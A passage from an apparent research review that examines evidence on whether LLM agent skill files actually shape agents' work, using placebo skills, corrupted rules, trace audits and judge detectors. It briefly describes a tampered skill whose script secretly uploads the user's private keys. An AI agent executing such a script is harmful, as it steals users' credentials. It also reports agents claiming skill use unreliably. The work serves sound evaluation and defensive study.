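Hu and colleagues' example of a lost source shows how strict the scoring is. A Qwen2.5-14B team has to decide whether Fae is rough, and only the rule specialist has the Forward Chaining skill. Without the skill, the specialist adds a step that the rules don't support and the team wrongly answers "false", but with it, the specialist follows the valid chain and the team answers "true". When asked to assign credit, the team names the rule specialist as the most influential agent and as the source of the skills, but it calls those skills "logical reasoning" and "derivation" rather than Forward Chaining.

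The team identified the right agent and gave a fair description of what it did. The reply still counts as a lost source because it doesn't contain the words "Forward Chaining". That is a real failure for an auditor who has to find a particular file, but it doesn't show that the team had no idea where the influence came from.

This may be common in Qwen2.5-14B's team, which lost the source of every changed answer but disagreed with the removal test about the most influential teammate only 2% of the time. The team may mainly have had trouble naming the skill. But a team that names the rule specialist out of habit could also get 2%, so the figure doesn't prove that Qwen2.5-14B's team traced the influence.

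The team may also have had no way to know the skill's name. A single agent chooses from a list of skill names, and the program rejects anything else. "Logical reasoning" would have failed that check, so the teams evidently answered a more open question. If the specialist never mentioned Forward Chaining in its messages, the aggregator couldn't have reported it. Giving the skill to every specialist raised the rate of correctly naming the skill and its source from 3% to 25% for GPT-4.1-nano but lowered it from 31% to 19% for GPT-5-nano.

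The same strictness affects the rate of invented credit. If a team without a skill replies "logical reasoning, from the rule specialist", the reply counts as naming a skill or source that the team never received. But the team may only be describing its work in everyday language, in answer to a question that assumes it used skills. The same vague reply would count as lost credit if the team had a skill.

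With looser matching, a team without the skill might write "forward reasoning" and get credit for naming Forward Chaining. An evaluator could instead give the skill a name that no one would guess, and score the name and the holder separately. The published rates combine the two, so we can't tell from them how much of the failure comes from wording.

A team could also record sources as it works. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had agents in a five-stage chain pass on each claim with separate fields for its source, evidence and history. This preserved the claims' meaning better than passing text alone and reduced unsupported additions. Agents could pass on a skill's name in the same way, so the aggregator would no longer have to guess it. But the label would show only where a message came from. If a teammate paraphrases the message or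 combines it with others, it becomes unclear how much of the result still depends on the skill. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence, describes reliable tracing through such changes as an open problem.

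## Changing what the skill says

Deleting a skill removes its name, its wording and its procedure all at once, and it also shortens the prompt. If the answers change, a no-skill run can't show which of these differences mattered. To find out, an evaluator has to leave the skill in place and change one part of it. With invoice-tax, the changes might look like this:

| Change to invoice-tax | What stays the same | What a changed result suggests |
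|---|---|---|
| Reword the rounding rule | name and procedure | the agent is sensitive to wording |
| Rename the skill "currency-converter" | wording and procedure | the agent reacts to the label |
| Keep the name but insert a procedure for checking invoice numbers | name and layout | the procedure matters |
| Add a false rule | everything else | the agent obeys the false rule |
| Replace the instructions with meaningless text | name, length and layout | the agent was using the instructions |
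| Delete the instructions but keep the heading | name and heading | the agent was using the text below the heading |

### Placebo skills

The last two changes produce placebo skills. Like the inactive pill in a drug trial, a placebo skill separates the effect of the ingredient being tested from the effect of receiving anything at all. The total effect of a skill splits into two parts:

skill − no skill = (skill − placebo) + (placebo − no skill)

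Suppose an agent passes 60% of tasks with no skill, 66% with a placebo and 70% with the real skill. The skill adds 10 points, but only 4 of them come from its content. The other 6 come from something the placebo shares with it, such as a heading that tells the agent to draw on relevant guidance.

However, any placebo text might affect the agent. Random symbols may confuse it, and a sensible procedure for another task may mislead it. If the placebo worsens performance, the difference between the skill and placebo results will overstate how much the skill's content helps. An evaluator can guard against this by using more than one kind of placebo and keeping the no-skill run. The placebo also has to reach the agent in the same way as the skill. If the agent normally searches for skills, the search should return the placebo, because searching may affect the result.

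### Wording, name and procedure

Hu and colleagues tested several of these changes on Forward Chaining, their skill for logic problems. For the name swap, they put its procedure under the heading "Contradiction Checking". For the content swap, they kept the heading "Forward Chaining" but inserted the Contradiction Checking procedure, in which the agent tries to derive the opposite of a proposed answer and revises the answer if it succeeds. For the corrupted version, they kept the skill's structure and added a rule that permits backward steps.

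The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the no-skill run:

| Model | Accuracy, no skill | Original | Reworded | New name | New content | Corrupted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29% | +52 | +56 | +50 | −1 | +50 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 39% | +49 | +47 | +43 | +7 | +46 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | +17 | +14 | +16 | +1 | +15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −19 |
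| Eight other models | 47% to 94% | −5 to +3 | −5 to +5 | −3 to +4 | −4 to +1 | −1 to +3 |

GPT-5.4-mini's large gain didn't depend on the skill's original wording or name, but it did depend on the procedure. The model had 169 helpful flips and 6 harmful ones with the reworded skill, and 155 and 4 with the new name, but 19 and 22 with the new content. (The counts for the reworded skill imply a gain of 54 points, slightly less than the published 56.) GPT-5.4-nano showed nearly the same pattern, with 150 helpful and 8 harmful flips for the reworded skill, 136 and 8 for the new name, and 26 and 6 for the new content.

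Hu and colleagues conclude that most of a skill's influence comes from its procedural content. The evidence comes from three of the twelve models. The other nine gained at most 5 points from any version of the skill, so there was almost no benefit to attribute to the wording, the name or the procedure. On the mathematics problems, the accuracy of the six models changed by between −2 and +5 points across all six versions. GPT-5.4-nano, which gained 49 points from the correct skill on logic, gained 1 point in mathematics.

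Contradiction Checking is also a valid way to solve logic problems, so the content swap isn't a placebo test. If it helps too, the comparison understates how much Forward Chaining's content contributes. This may explain GPT-5.4-nano's remaining gain of 7 points. If helpful and harmful flips were equally likely, a split as uneven as 26 to 6 would occur only about once in 2,000 tests.

The reworded skill could also have been used to measure noise. It means the same as the original, so any answers that differ between the two must have changed because of wording or chance. A change of content would have to alter more answers than rewording does to show an effect beyond noise. Hu and colleagues compare each version only with the no-skill run, so their figures don't show how many individual answers differed between the two wordings.

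The agents' claims to have used the skill did not reliably depend on whether they had the right procedure. Qwen2.5-14B claimed the skill in 97% of runs when it had the right name and the wrong procedure, but in only 71% when it had the right procedure and the wrong name, even though only the right procedure improved its accuracy. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model claimed the skill less often with the right name and the wrong procedure (30%) than with the right procedure and the wrong name (88%).

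### Adding a false rule

The corrupted skill permits backward steps that lead into the problems' distracting rules, which end in the wrong answer. GPT-5-mini scored 19 points lower with the corrupted skill than with the correct one, but the other eleven models' scores stayed within 4 points.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the eleven models disobeyed the false rule. The rule permits backward steps but doesn't require them, so a model can follow the whole skill without taking one. A rule that required a backward step would be a better test of obedience.

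Hu and colleagues also report that the corrupted skill changed answers more often at some proof depths than at others. For eleven of the models, reliance varied by at least 10 points across the five depths, and the median range was 17 points. They take this to mean that the false procedure becomes more or less active as problems get longer. But there are only 60 problems at each depth, so a model with the same 30% chance of changing its answer at every depth would still show a range of about 14 points.

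### Filler returned by a search

Cho and Park ran placebo tests on two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, that had done worse on programming tasks when they fetched skills. They changed what the search returned: normal skills, irrelevant skills, misleading or inconsistent text, or uninformative filler. The table gives their measure RAE in percentage points, so a negative figure means more harmful flips than helpful ones:

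| Text returned | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Normal skills | −15.9 | −17.9 |
| Irrelevant skills | −15.1 | −15.4 |
| Corrupted text | −9.1 | −17.2 |
| Filler | −10.2 | −5.0 |

The effect was negative in every case, so badly written skills can't be the only cause of the losses. Gemini lost 17.9 points with the normal skills and 5.0 with filler, but the 13-point difference can't safely be attributed to the normal skills' content because the two figures come from different tasks. The normal figure pools three sets of 80 tasks, whereas the controls repeated one set.

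Cho and Park also compared normal skills with filler on the same tasks, in three repeats. Gemini did worse with normal skills than with filler by 7.7, 14.0 and 3.8 points, but only the 14.0-point difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. DeepSeek did slightly better with normal skills, by 4.1, 4.1 and 0.0 points, although the table suggests the opposite. Cho and Park conclude that these comparisons don't identify a single way in which content affects the result.

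The amount of text doesn't seem to explain the losses either. Gemini still did worse when each search returned one or five skills instead of three. Some of the harm may come from handling the search itself. In about 16% of DeepSeek's harmful flips, a judge model found a formatting failure, such as text from the tool leaking into the final answer.

A fifth control kept the search tool but made it return nothing. This could separate the effect of having a search tool from the effect of receiving text. RAE counts only tasks on which a search returned something, so it is undefined for this control, and an evaluator would have to compare results over the whole benchmark.

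### Lessons from past runs

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agent systems that reuse their own experience, using 13 models and nine benchmarks. The benchmarks included question answering, mathematics, web tasks and simulated household tasks.

These agents can receive experience in two forms. One is the full record of a successful past run, with each action and its result. The other is a short lesson drawn from past runs, such as advice to look up a person's exact name when search results are ambiguous. The lessons are closer to skills because they are advice on how to act.

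The researchers removed or altered each form of experience. They deleted everything but the heading from the full records, shuffled the steps, or substituted records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, damaged some of their words, or replaced them with irrelevant statements or strings of symbols.

Changes to the full records often had large effects. On 134 household tasks, a team of agents built on Qwen3-235B succeeded 78.4% of the time with its normal experience and 47.8% when one set of records was replaced with irrelevant ones. When the lessons were replaced with symbols instead, it succeeded 77.6% of the time, one task fewer than normal. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the records of the team's own runs lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%. These effects may be partly due to imitation, since the records also serve as worked examples and an agent may copy the disorder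 of a shuffled one.

In another system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% on 100 factual questions with normal lessons and between 47% and 56% with altered ones. Larger models didn't use lessons more reliably than smaller ones. In tests of six Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, success rates rose with size but still depended little on the lessons' content.

The agents might have overlooked the lessons because the full records were more useful. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested ReasoningBank, which provides only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's success rate in all four groups of web tasks. But corrupting them, or replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols, changed the success rate little and sometimes raised it slightly. In the placebo formula, the gain came mostly from the difference between placebo and no lessons. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the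 agent benefits more from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text, than from the advice.

This conclusion relies on success rates, which can miss an effect of the altered lessons. The lessons may have helped the agents solve some tasks and made them fail as many others, leaving the success rate unchanged.

### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues propose three reasons why agents make poor use of lessons. The first is that lessons are often vague or don't fit the task. To examine this, they looked at web tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed when given them. They sorted the failures into distraction from the goal, reliance on outdated assumptions about a page, and jumping to conclusions. Distraction accounted for 87% of Qwen3-14B's failures on content-management tasks, while jumping to conclusions accounted for half of Gemini-2.5-Flash's failures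 on map tasks.

These failures count against the claim that agents disregard lessons, because a lesson can't mislead an agent that ignores it. Some may be due to chance, since the analysis left out tasks that changed in the other direction. But in at least one example, the agent clearly acted on a lesson. When asked about the refund for an order cancelled in 2022, it noted a lesson against opening an order's details when the total was visible. It then reported $2,126.32 for an order from October 2022. Without lessons, the agent opened a different order and reported $365.42.

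The published evaluation marks the second answer as correct and the first as a failure. This looks like an error, because another example in the paper dates the $365.42 order to May 2023, so it could not have been cancelled in 2022. The lesson may have done no harm here.

The second proposed cause is a bias inside the model. Zhao and colleagues estimated how strongly the output responds to small changes in the model's internal representation of each part of the prompt. The lessons had low scores throughout, the full records had moderate scores, and the agent's current run dominated in the later layers. But the lessons section scored higher in the early and middle layers when it was empty, so these scores don't simply measure useful information.

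The third cause is that many tasks don't require help. A model that already knows the facts has little to gain from experience, whether it gets full records or lessons. Qwen3-32B was tested on two sets of 100 questions that required it to combine several facts. With normal experience, it answered 62% of the first set and 48% of the second correctly. With altered records or lessons, it scored 63% to 65% on the first and 43% to 47% on the second. Differences this small could be chance.

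### Supplying knowledge or steadying the procedure

A skill's content can help by giving the agent a fact it lacked or by leading it to carry out familiar steps in a reliable order. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects on command-line and SkillsBench tasks in *Demystifying Agent Skills*. They compared three runs of each task: one without past experience, one with cleaned-up records of earlier attempts (workflow memory), and one with a skill distilled from the same attempts.

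A judge model labelled 528 such sets of three runs by how the skill had worked. "Procedural anchor" meant that the skill gave a usable procedure, order of steps, checklist or plan for checking the work. "Knowledge injection" meant that it supplied concrete knowledge the agent otherwise lacked. The remaining labels were for a useful warning, no meaningful use and harmful guidance. The judge chose procedural anchor in 65.7% of cases and knowledge injection in 4.5%.

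These percentages come from a judge's interpretation, not from changing the skills. In the paper's human check, one person confirmed 238 descriptive labels against the logs and sorted them into twelve categories of success and failure, agreeing with the model's sorting 95.8% of the time. The check did not cover the judge's decisions between procedure and knowledge.

Calling a skill a "procedural anchor" also doesn't mean that it changed the outcome. Without experience, the agents failed in only about 41% of the 528 comparisons. So in at least about a quarter of all comparisons, the judge called the skill an anchor even though the agent had solved the task without it.

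The low figure for knowledge probably depends on where the skills came from. Jiang and colleagues made them from agents' earlier attempts at the same tasks, so the agents could already find much of that knowledge on their own. A skill written by an expert, such as the one that gave the right probability distribution for the SkillsBench flood task, may supply more knowledge that agents couldn't find themselves.

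The kinds of failure that fell most are consistent with steadier execution. Failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs without experience to 0.2% with skills, and output in the wrong format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Errors in the algorithm fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%.

The experiments also provide stronger evidence that content matters, because they varied the source of the skills while keeping the format the same. Some skills came from five successful attempts at a task and others from five failed ones:

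| Harness and benchmark | No experience | Skill from successes | Skill from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.4% | 75.5% | 51.6% |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8% | 72.5% | 45.0% |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench Pro | 53.9% | 74.5% | 43.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemini CLI, SkillsBench | 47.6% | 74.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench Pro | 56.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

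In all six rows, skills made from successful attempts raised the success rate and skills made from failed attempts lowered it. This suggests that the content of a skill file mattered, not just its presence. Skills also worked better when their writer had information about which attempts had succeeded. For Gemini CLI on Terminal-Bench 2.0, skills made from three successful and two failed attempts led to 74.6% success with that information and 40.0% without it.

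Jiang and colleagues also tested whether any short procedural advice would work as well as the full skill. On 26 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, the success rate was 47.7% with a brief plan based on the task instructions, 59.2% with a template that told the agent to test first, and 79.2% with the full skill. The plan and template were shorter than the skill, so they aren't exact placebos, but the results show that a generic plan did not match the full skill.

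None of these comparisons separates the effect of a skill's facts from the effect of its steps, because a skill made from successful attempts is likely to contain better facts and better steps. An evaluator could separate the two effects by testing one version of the skill that keeps the facts but scrambles the order of the steps, and another that keeps the steps but removes file names, settings and other specifics.

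### Neglect or sensible correction

The experiments broadly indicate that a skill's content matters most when it is specific and addresses something the agent would otherwise get wrong. Forward Chaining warned the GPT-5.4 models against the kind of mistake they seemed to be making, and skills made from successful attempts described what had worked on the same task. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues mostly tested general advice, and Cho and Park used standard techniques that their models may already have known.

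The effect of text without useful content varies between studies. Filler seemed to help the web agents in ReasoningBank, while DeepSeek and Gemini did worse when a search returned it. An evaluator therefore can't assume a standard placebo effect and subtract it from the result.

It is also hard to interpret a result where corrupting the text doesn't change the agent's behavior. Zhao and colleagues count an agent as faithful to its experience if altering the experience significantly changes its behavior. By this standard, an agent that notices damaged advice and works around it is unfaithful, even though a careful person would do the same. Their published example of corruption is easy to repair because it replaces only a few words with error codes. The advice to look up an "exact name or title" loses the word "title" but still makes sense.

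An agent can't repair a string of symbols, so the results with filler are better evidence that the content of the lessons didn't matter. But inattention to the lessons doesn't fully explain the ReasoningBank results either, because removing the lessons lowered the agent's success rate. The heading, an instruction to use past experience, may have had its own effect.

Three of the models that received the corrupted logic skill probably didn't neglect it. GPT-5.4-mini gained 50 points with the false rule and 52 without it, but gained nothing when the whole procedure was different. So it must have used the skill while mostly avoiding the backward steps that the false rule allowed. The same reasoning applies to GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen2.5-14B. For the eight models that barely responded to any version, the results can't distinguish neglect from correction.

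A better test would change the skill so that an agent gets a different answer depending on whether it follows the new rule, ignores the skill or corrects the rule. Suppose the firm's invoice-tax skill now says to round the tax on each line *up* to the next cent, which is unusual. For three lines of €10.02, an agent that follows the rule will get €36.09. An agent that ignores the skill and rounds once at the end will get €36.07. An agent that rounds each line but treats "up" as a mistake will round normally and get €36.06. If repeated runs consistently give one of these totals, the evaluator can tell how the agent treated the rule.

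The test can't show whether the agent was right to treat the rule as a mistake. If the firm does round up, an agent that "corrects" the rule will produce a wrong invoice, and it may have no way of knowing the firm's practice.

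## Comparing what agents do with and without the skill

On the €72.00 invoice, the agent reaches the same total with and without the invoice-tax skill, but its action logs differ. An evaluator who compares the logs can therefore notice an influence that a comparison of answers misses. But an agent rarely does a task exactly the same way twice, so the logs will also differ for reasons unrelated to the skill.

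### How Counterfactual Trace Auditing works

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, turned this comparison into an automatic procedure. It takes two logs of the same task by the same agent, one with the skill and one without. The logs include the reasoning text between actions. Fixed rules do all the analysis, in six steps:

1. A program turns each log into a list of events of five kinds: reading, writing, searching, running a command and reasoning.
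2. It divides each list into phases. Orientation lasts until the first write, implementation contains the edits, and validation contains tests and builds. Debugging contains edits made after a failed test, and finalization contains the closing actions.
3. It lines up the phases of the two runs in order, preferring to match phases of the same kind.
4. Within each matched pair of phases, it matches intents. An intent is a passage of reasoning together with the actions that follow it, and two intents match if their wording is similar enough.
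5. It compares the actions under matched intents. It records a divergence if the agents worked on different files, wrote different content, got different outcomes from similar actions, or if only one of them acted. A separate pass adds any file that only the agent with the skill wrote to.
6. Five detectors score each divergence from 0 to 1 and assign their label at 0.5 or above. A divergence can get several labels or none.

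The examples in this table are invented, and the counts follow from the published averages per task:

| Pattern | What the detector looks for | Example with invoice-tax | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural scaffolding (constructive) | the agent follows a sequence of steps from the skill that the other run lacks | it calculates, rounds and adds in the skill's order | 11 |
| Edge-case prompting (constructive) | the agent adds a check for a case that the skill lists | it looks for tax-exempt lines | 186 |
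| Redundant exploration (neutral) | the agent does extra work and ends up with much the same result | it recalculates a correct total three times | 42 |
| Surface anchoring (destructive) | the agent copies text from the skill that doesn't fit the project | it copies the template's 20% rate into an invoice taxed at 10% | 184 |
| Concept bleed (destructive) | the agent adds content that nobody asked for | it also writes a guide to sales tax | 99 |

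### Results on 49 software tasks

Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 tasks from SWE-Skills-Bench, once with the skill and once without. The average share of unit tests passed was 0.3 percentage points higher with the skill, and the share was the same in both runs on 45 tasks. The paired logs from these runs contained 696 divergences and 522 pattern labels.

The pass rate had little room to rise because 37 of the tasks were already at or above 90% without the skill. Zhou and colleagues stress that these tasks account for 80% of the labels, but they are also 76% of the tasks. They averaged 14.4 divergences each, compared with 14.1 for the ten tasks that started between 50% and 90%. The agents' behavior with and without the skill therefore differed about as much whether or not the pass rate had much room to rise.

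Scores on those ten mid-range tasks rose by 3.6 points on average, all of it from three tasks. Zhou and colleagues say that the gains often required far more tokens, with runs using the skill averaging 2.77 times as many. But one task, with a ratio of 22.24, accounts for most of that average. The other nine averaged about 0.6, so the agent usually used fewer tokens with the skill. Some of the ratios look like recording errors. On one task, the run with the skill is recorded as using 1% of the tokens of the no-skill run while passing the same share of tests.

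The claim that each level of difficulty has its own typical pattern is also weakly supported. In the full text of *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, edge-case prompting is the most common label on mid-range tasks, but it leads concept bleed by only 30 labels to 26. The paper's conference abstract puts concept bleed first.

### A run that ended early and a template that worked

The pass rate fell on only one task, which was to write a set of prompts and a script to evaluate them. The agent passed every unit test without the skill and 80% with it. According to Zhou and colleagues, the agent with the skill stopped at the skill's last step, "commit and document", while the agent without it went on to validate its work. They call this early stop "premature closure". None of the five detectors flagged any of the nine divergences, so the method did not label the one skill that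 seemed to do harm.

The published logs only partly support this explanation. Each agent wrote a test suite and ran it once. Afterwards, the agent with the skill ran its script once more, and the agent without it ran its script twice more. The published excerpt from the skill doesn't contain the "commit and document" step. The skill may have led the agent to stop early, but there was only one run per condition, so the agent may also have stopped sooner by chance.

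In the other case, a skill for writing safe shell scripts raised the pass rate from 73% to 91%, which would be consistent with passing eight of eleven tests without the skill and ten with it. The agent copied the skill's template almost word for word, including a line that makes a script stop at the first error. It also wrote a document about defensive patterns. Ten of the 16 labels on this task were surface anchoring, which Zhou and colleagues classify as destructive.

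The paper counts copying as surface anchoring only if the copied text is incompatible with the project. Here at least some of the copied text worked and probably contributed to the higher score, so the detector doesn't reliably separate harmful copying from useful copying. The 37 tasks with high starting scores raise the same doubt. They have 162 surface-anchoring labels, but none are on the only task where the pass rate fell, so either the tests missed the damage or much of the copying was harmless.

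### The missing comparison of two no-skill runs

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They chose to cover all 49 tasks once instead of 17 tasks three times, so they can't estimate how much runs of the same task vary. They didn't check the phases or the labels against human judgements. They also say their comparison describes how two runs differed and doesn't strictly estimate the skill's causal effect.

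The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison between two no-skill runs of the same task. Pairs of runs with and without the skill differ in about 14 places on average, but the published figures don't show how many of those differences would appear without the skill. If two no-skill runs differed in 12 places, the skill would account for only about two of the 14, whereas if they differed in three, it would account for about 11.

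In one of their examples, a Clojure programming task, the two agents searched the code with different queries in a different order, then passed the same share of tests. Zhou and colleagues attribute the different searches to the skill's advice on which tools to prefer. But the published part of the log contains only ordinary searches and no use of the tools the skill recommends, and two agents without the skill might have differed just as much.

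Other experiments suggest that an agent's behavior varies a lot between runs even when the settings stay the same. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran 77 SkillsBench tasks three times each with unchanged settings. They scored the similarity of the runs from 0, if they had no commands, files or internet hosts in common, to 1, if they used the same ones in the same proportions. With the model GPT-5.6 Terra, runs of the same task averaged 0.60, while groups that mixed runs of two different tasks averaged 0.30. *Rep2Skill* (2026) found that a small model given an empty skill file took substantially different paths on repeated attempts at the same simulated household task.

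*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on a set of software tasks. Runs of the same configuration on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text they generated. Since runs diverge early even without any change to the skill, early divergence isn't evidence of the skill's influence. This undermines a conclusion of the audit, in which Zhou and colleagues found 84% of divergences in the orientation and implementation phases and suggested that skills mostly change what the agent attends to early on.

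The average change of 0.3 points is no more informative. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a one-point gain on a benchmark of 500 tasks takes about 36 runs. One run of 49 tasks therefore can't show that the skills helped or that they made no difference. Jiang and colleagues compared how often agents failed with and without skills, and their main analysis also used a single trial per task and condition.

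*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) includes the kind of control the audit lacks. It randomly split repeated runs of the same agent setup into two groups and tested whether the groups differed on six measures, such as the number of actions and the share spent exploring. The groups appeared to differ on at least one measure in 30.5% of the splits, but on three or more in only 0.8%. Two different setups differed on three or more measures in 96.7% of comparisons. Adding one skill probably changes behavior less than changing the whole setup does, so a skill's effect may be harder to detect.

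Chance should affect the audit's labels less than its divergences, because four of the five detectors check for a match with the skill's text. An evaluator could measure the remaining error by applying the detectors to two no-skill runs and treating one as the skill run, since every label would then be a false alarm.

### Repeated runs with the same knowledge in different files

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJuror*, used a stronger design, with five runs per condition on 82 SkillsBench tasks. They wrote two versions of each skill with the same knowledge, one in a single file and the other with a short main file that pointed to supporting files. GPT-5.4 passed 29.0% of runs with no skill, 42.0% with the single-file version and 46.1% with the multi-file version.

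The division changed the agent's behavior more clearly than its results. The average number of skill files it touched rose from 1.18 to 3.85 per run, partly because there were more files to open. A model judge also counted how often the agent applied what it found, for instance in code or a check, and this rose from 1.33 to 3.92 times per run. The pass rate rose by 4.1 points, but the margin of error is 6.0 points, so the gain could be chance.

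More use of a skill doesn't guarantee a better result. On a task about detecting a planet's orbital period, the agent used the supporting files heavily but still missed the required numerical answer. On a task about reproducing a machine-learning method, the divided version of the skill led the agent to a reference file and a quick test, and it passed all five runs instead of none.

### Libraries that agents built but seldom reused

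Earlier research on mathematics showed that higher scores can be credited to reuse that rarely happens. LEGO-Prover had a language model build its own library of proven lemmas, and TroVE had one build a library of Python functions. Both papers reported higher accuracy than simpler methods. *TroVE* (2024) reported that a 7-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4 on questions about images "by making and (re-)using tools".

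In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked LEGO-Prover's logs and found that it had accumulated over 20,000 lemmas. The model received only 1,233 of them in attempts that solved a problem, and just one appeared word for word in two solutions. They also reran TroVE on 3,201 mathematics questions and found 15 functions in its final libraries. The model reused two of these functions, in a total of three correct solutions.

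They then stopped TroVE from using its library but still gave it 15 attempts per question. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects and fell slightly in the fourth. They suspected that the original gains came from choosing the most common answer among many attempts and, for LEGO-Prover, from correcting failed proofs.

Later work suggested a simpler cause, the number of attempts. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave the same model 15 attempts without any library. It scored 24%, twice the figure originally reported for that baseline. After they fixed a fault in how TroVE chose its answer, TroVE scored 25%, and the one-point difference wasn't statistically significant.

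Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, reached a similar conclusion about LEGO-Prover. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 solutions contained a library lemma word for word, so the model could use what it was given. But no lemma appeared in more than one solution. Each LEGO-Prover attempt also cost about six times as much as an attempt with a simpler method. At equal cost, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5% of the problems and the simpler method solved 35.9%. More capable models did about equally well with either method, though the samples were much smaller.

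Berlot-Attwell co-wrote all three critiques, so they aren't independent replications. The models are old, and the mathematics problems may have offered little worth reusing. A search for copied text can miss an idea that the model took from a lemma and rewrote, although the 2025 paper also looked for partial copies and found no sign of reuse. The main lesson for skills is that runs with and without the skill need the same budget. If an agent with a skill makes more attempts or works longer, part of its gain may come from the extra work.

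### Process and cost in LH-Bench

Skills can also make an agent's work cheaper. Gupta and Chandwani (2026), in *LH-Bench*, compared runs with and without an expert's skill for turning website designs into working code. The skill tells the agent to inspect the design first, extract its colours and other style settings, and preview the result before going on. Three judge models scored the process from 1 to 5:

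| Harness | Pairs of runs | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2 | 2.06 | 2.93 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 3.23 | 3.38 |
| Gemini CLI | 2 | 2.78 | 2.83 |

Codex improved most at checking its builds, from 1.00 to 2.67. Claude Code's average cost fell from $6.45 to $3.75 per run, which Gupta and Chandwani attribute to less backtracking. They report that only two of the seven runs without the skill produced a deployable website, but don't give the figure for the seven runs with it.

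With seven pairs on three tasks, these results are only suggestive, as Gupta and Chandwani acknowledge. The judges also scored process by criteria that follow the same workflow as the skill, so an agent that never saw the skill loses points for working differently, even if its way is just as good. Cost and deployment are better measures here because they don't depend on those criteria.

### What an action log can prove

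In one of Bühler and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to find the fabricated entries in a bibliography. In all three runs, it read the skill's main file and passed all nine tests. It tried to use one of the skill's scripts in only one run, and the script failed because a software component was missing. In that run, the agent identified the fakes from their odd reference numbers and from failed searches in Crossref, a database of publications.

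The skill recommends checking entries in Crossref, and the agent did so in all three runs. It may have taken that step from the skill or thought of it unaided, and we can't tell which from the log. Bühler and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the agent ignored the skill's guidance. The same uncertainty affects their broader finding that agents reached the result without the skill's guidance in 17% of the tasks on which all three runs passed.

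Steps that an agent rarely takes without the skill are better evidence. In an example from *Agent Skills Matter* (2026), GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet correctly with and without a skill. With the skill, it looked for merged cells before editing, then reopened the old and new files to compare their formulas and unchanged cells. It did neither without the skill. If these checks appeared in most runs with the skill and almost none without it, they would show that the skill changed how the agent worked, even though both spreadsheets were acceptable.

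| What the log contains | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read SKILL.md | The text entered the context | Whether the agent acted on it |
| The agent ran a script from the skill | The agent executed the skill's code | Whether the script worked and its output affected the answer |
| Unusual text from the skill appears in the agent's work, but not in repeated no-skill runs | The skill's content reached the work | Whether it helped |
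| A distinctive step is common with the skill and rare without it | The skill changed the agent's conduct | Whether the result depended on that step |
| The agent never read SKILL.md | The agent didn't open the file itself | Whether the harness inserted the text, or the description alone had an effect |

The harness's log is also incomplete when the agent runs a script, because it records the command but not what the script does. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a tampered version of the bibliography skill, whose script uploads the user's private keys and then carries out the expected check. The harness records only one successful command. Their own system records every file a program opens and every host it contacts, so it also records the theft.

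## Judges and detectors that read a single trace

Repeating the whole task without a skill to check whether the skill mattered takes time and money. Hu and colleagues tested four detectors that try to tell from the run with the skill alone.

### Four detectors on 3,600 logic runs

Each detector sees only the run with the skill and predicts whether its answer differs from that of the no-skill run.

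- The agent's claim flags a run if the agent says afterwards that it used the skill.
- The mention detector flags a run if the phrase "forward chain" appears in the reasoning trace.
- The similarity detector compares numerical representations of the trace and the skill's text, and flags roughly the more similar half of each model's runs.
- A judge model reads the skill and the trace and predicts whether the procedure affected the answer.

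| Detector | Runs flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's claim | 95% | 32% | 90% |
| Mention | 7% | 37% | 8% |
| Similarity | 49% | 31% | 45% |
| Judge model | 76% | 31% | 69% |

The answer had changed in about 1,224 of the 3,600 runs, a base rate of 34%. The judge flagged about 2,736 runs, of which about 848 had changed answers. Its precision, the share of flagged runs with changed answers, was 31% (848 of 2,736). Its recall, the share of runs with changed answers that it flagged, was 69% (848 of 1,224).

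An evaluator who flagged 76% of the runs at random would expect to find 76% of the changed answers, with a precision of 34%. The judge, with a recall of 69%, did slightly worse than that, and so did the agent's claim and the similarity detector. Mentions did slightly better, but they flagged so few runs that the advantage is about seven changed answers, which could be chance. Hu and colleagues conclude that a single run can't show whether an answer depended on a skill, because it doesn't contain the answer the agent would have given without the skill.

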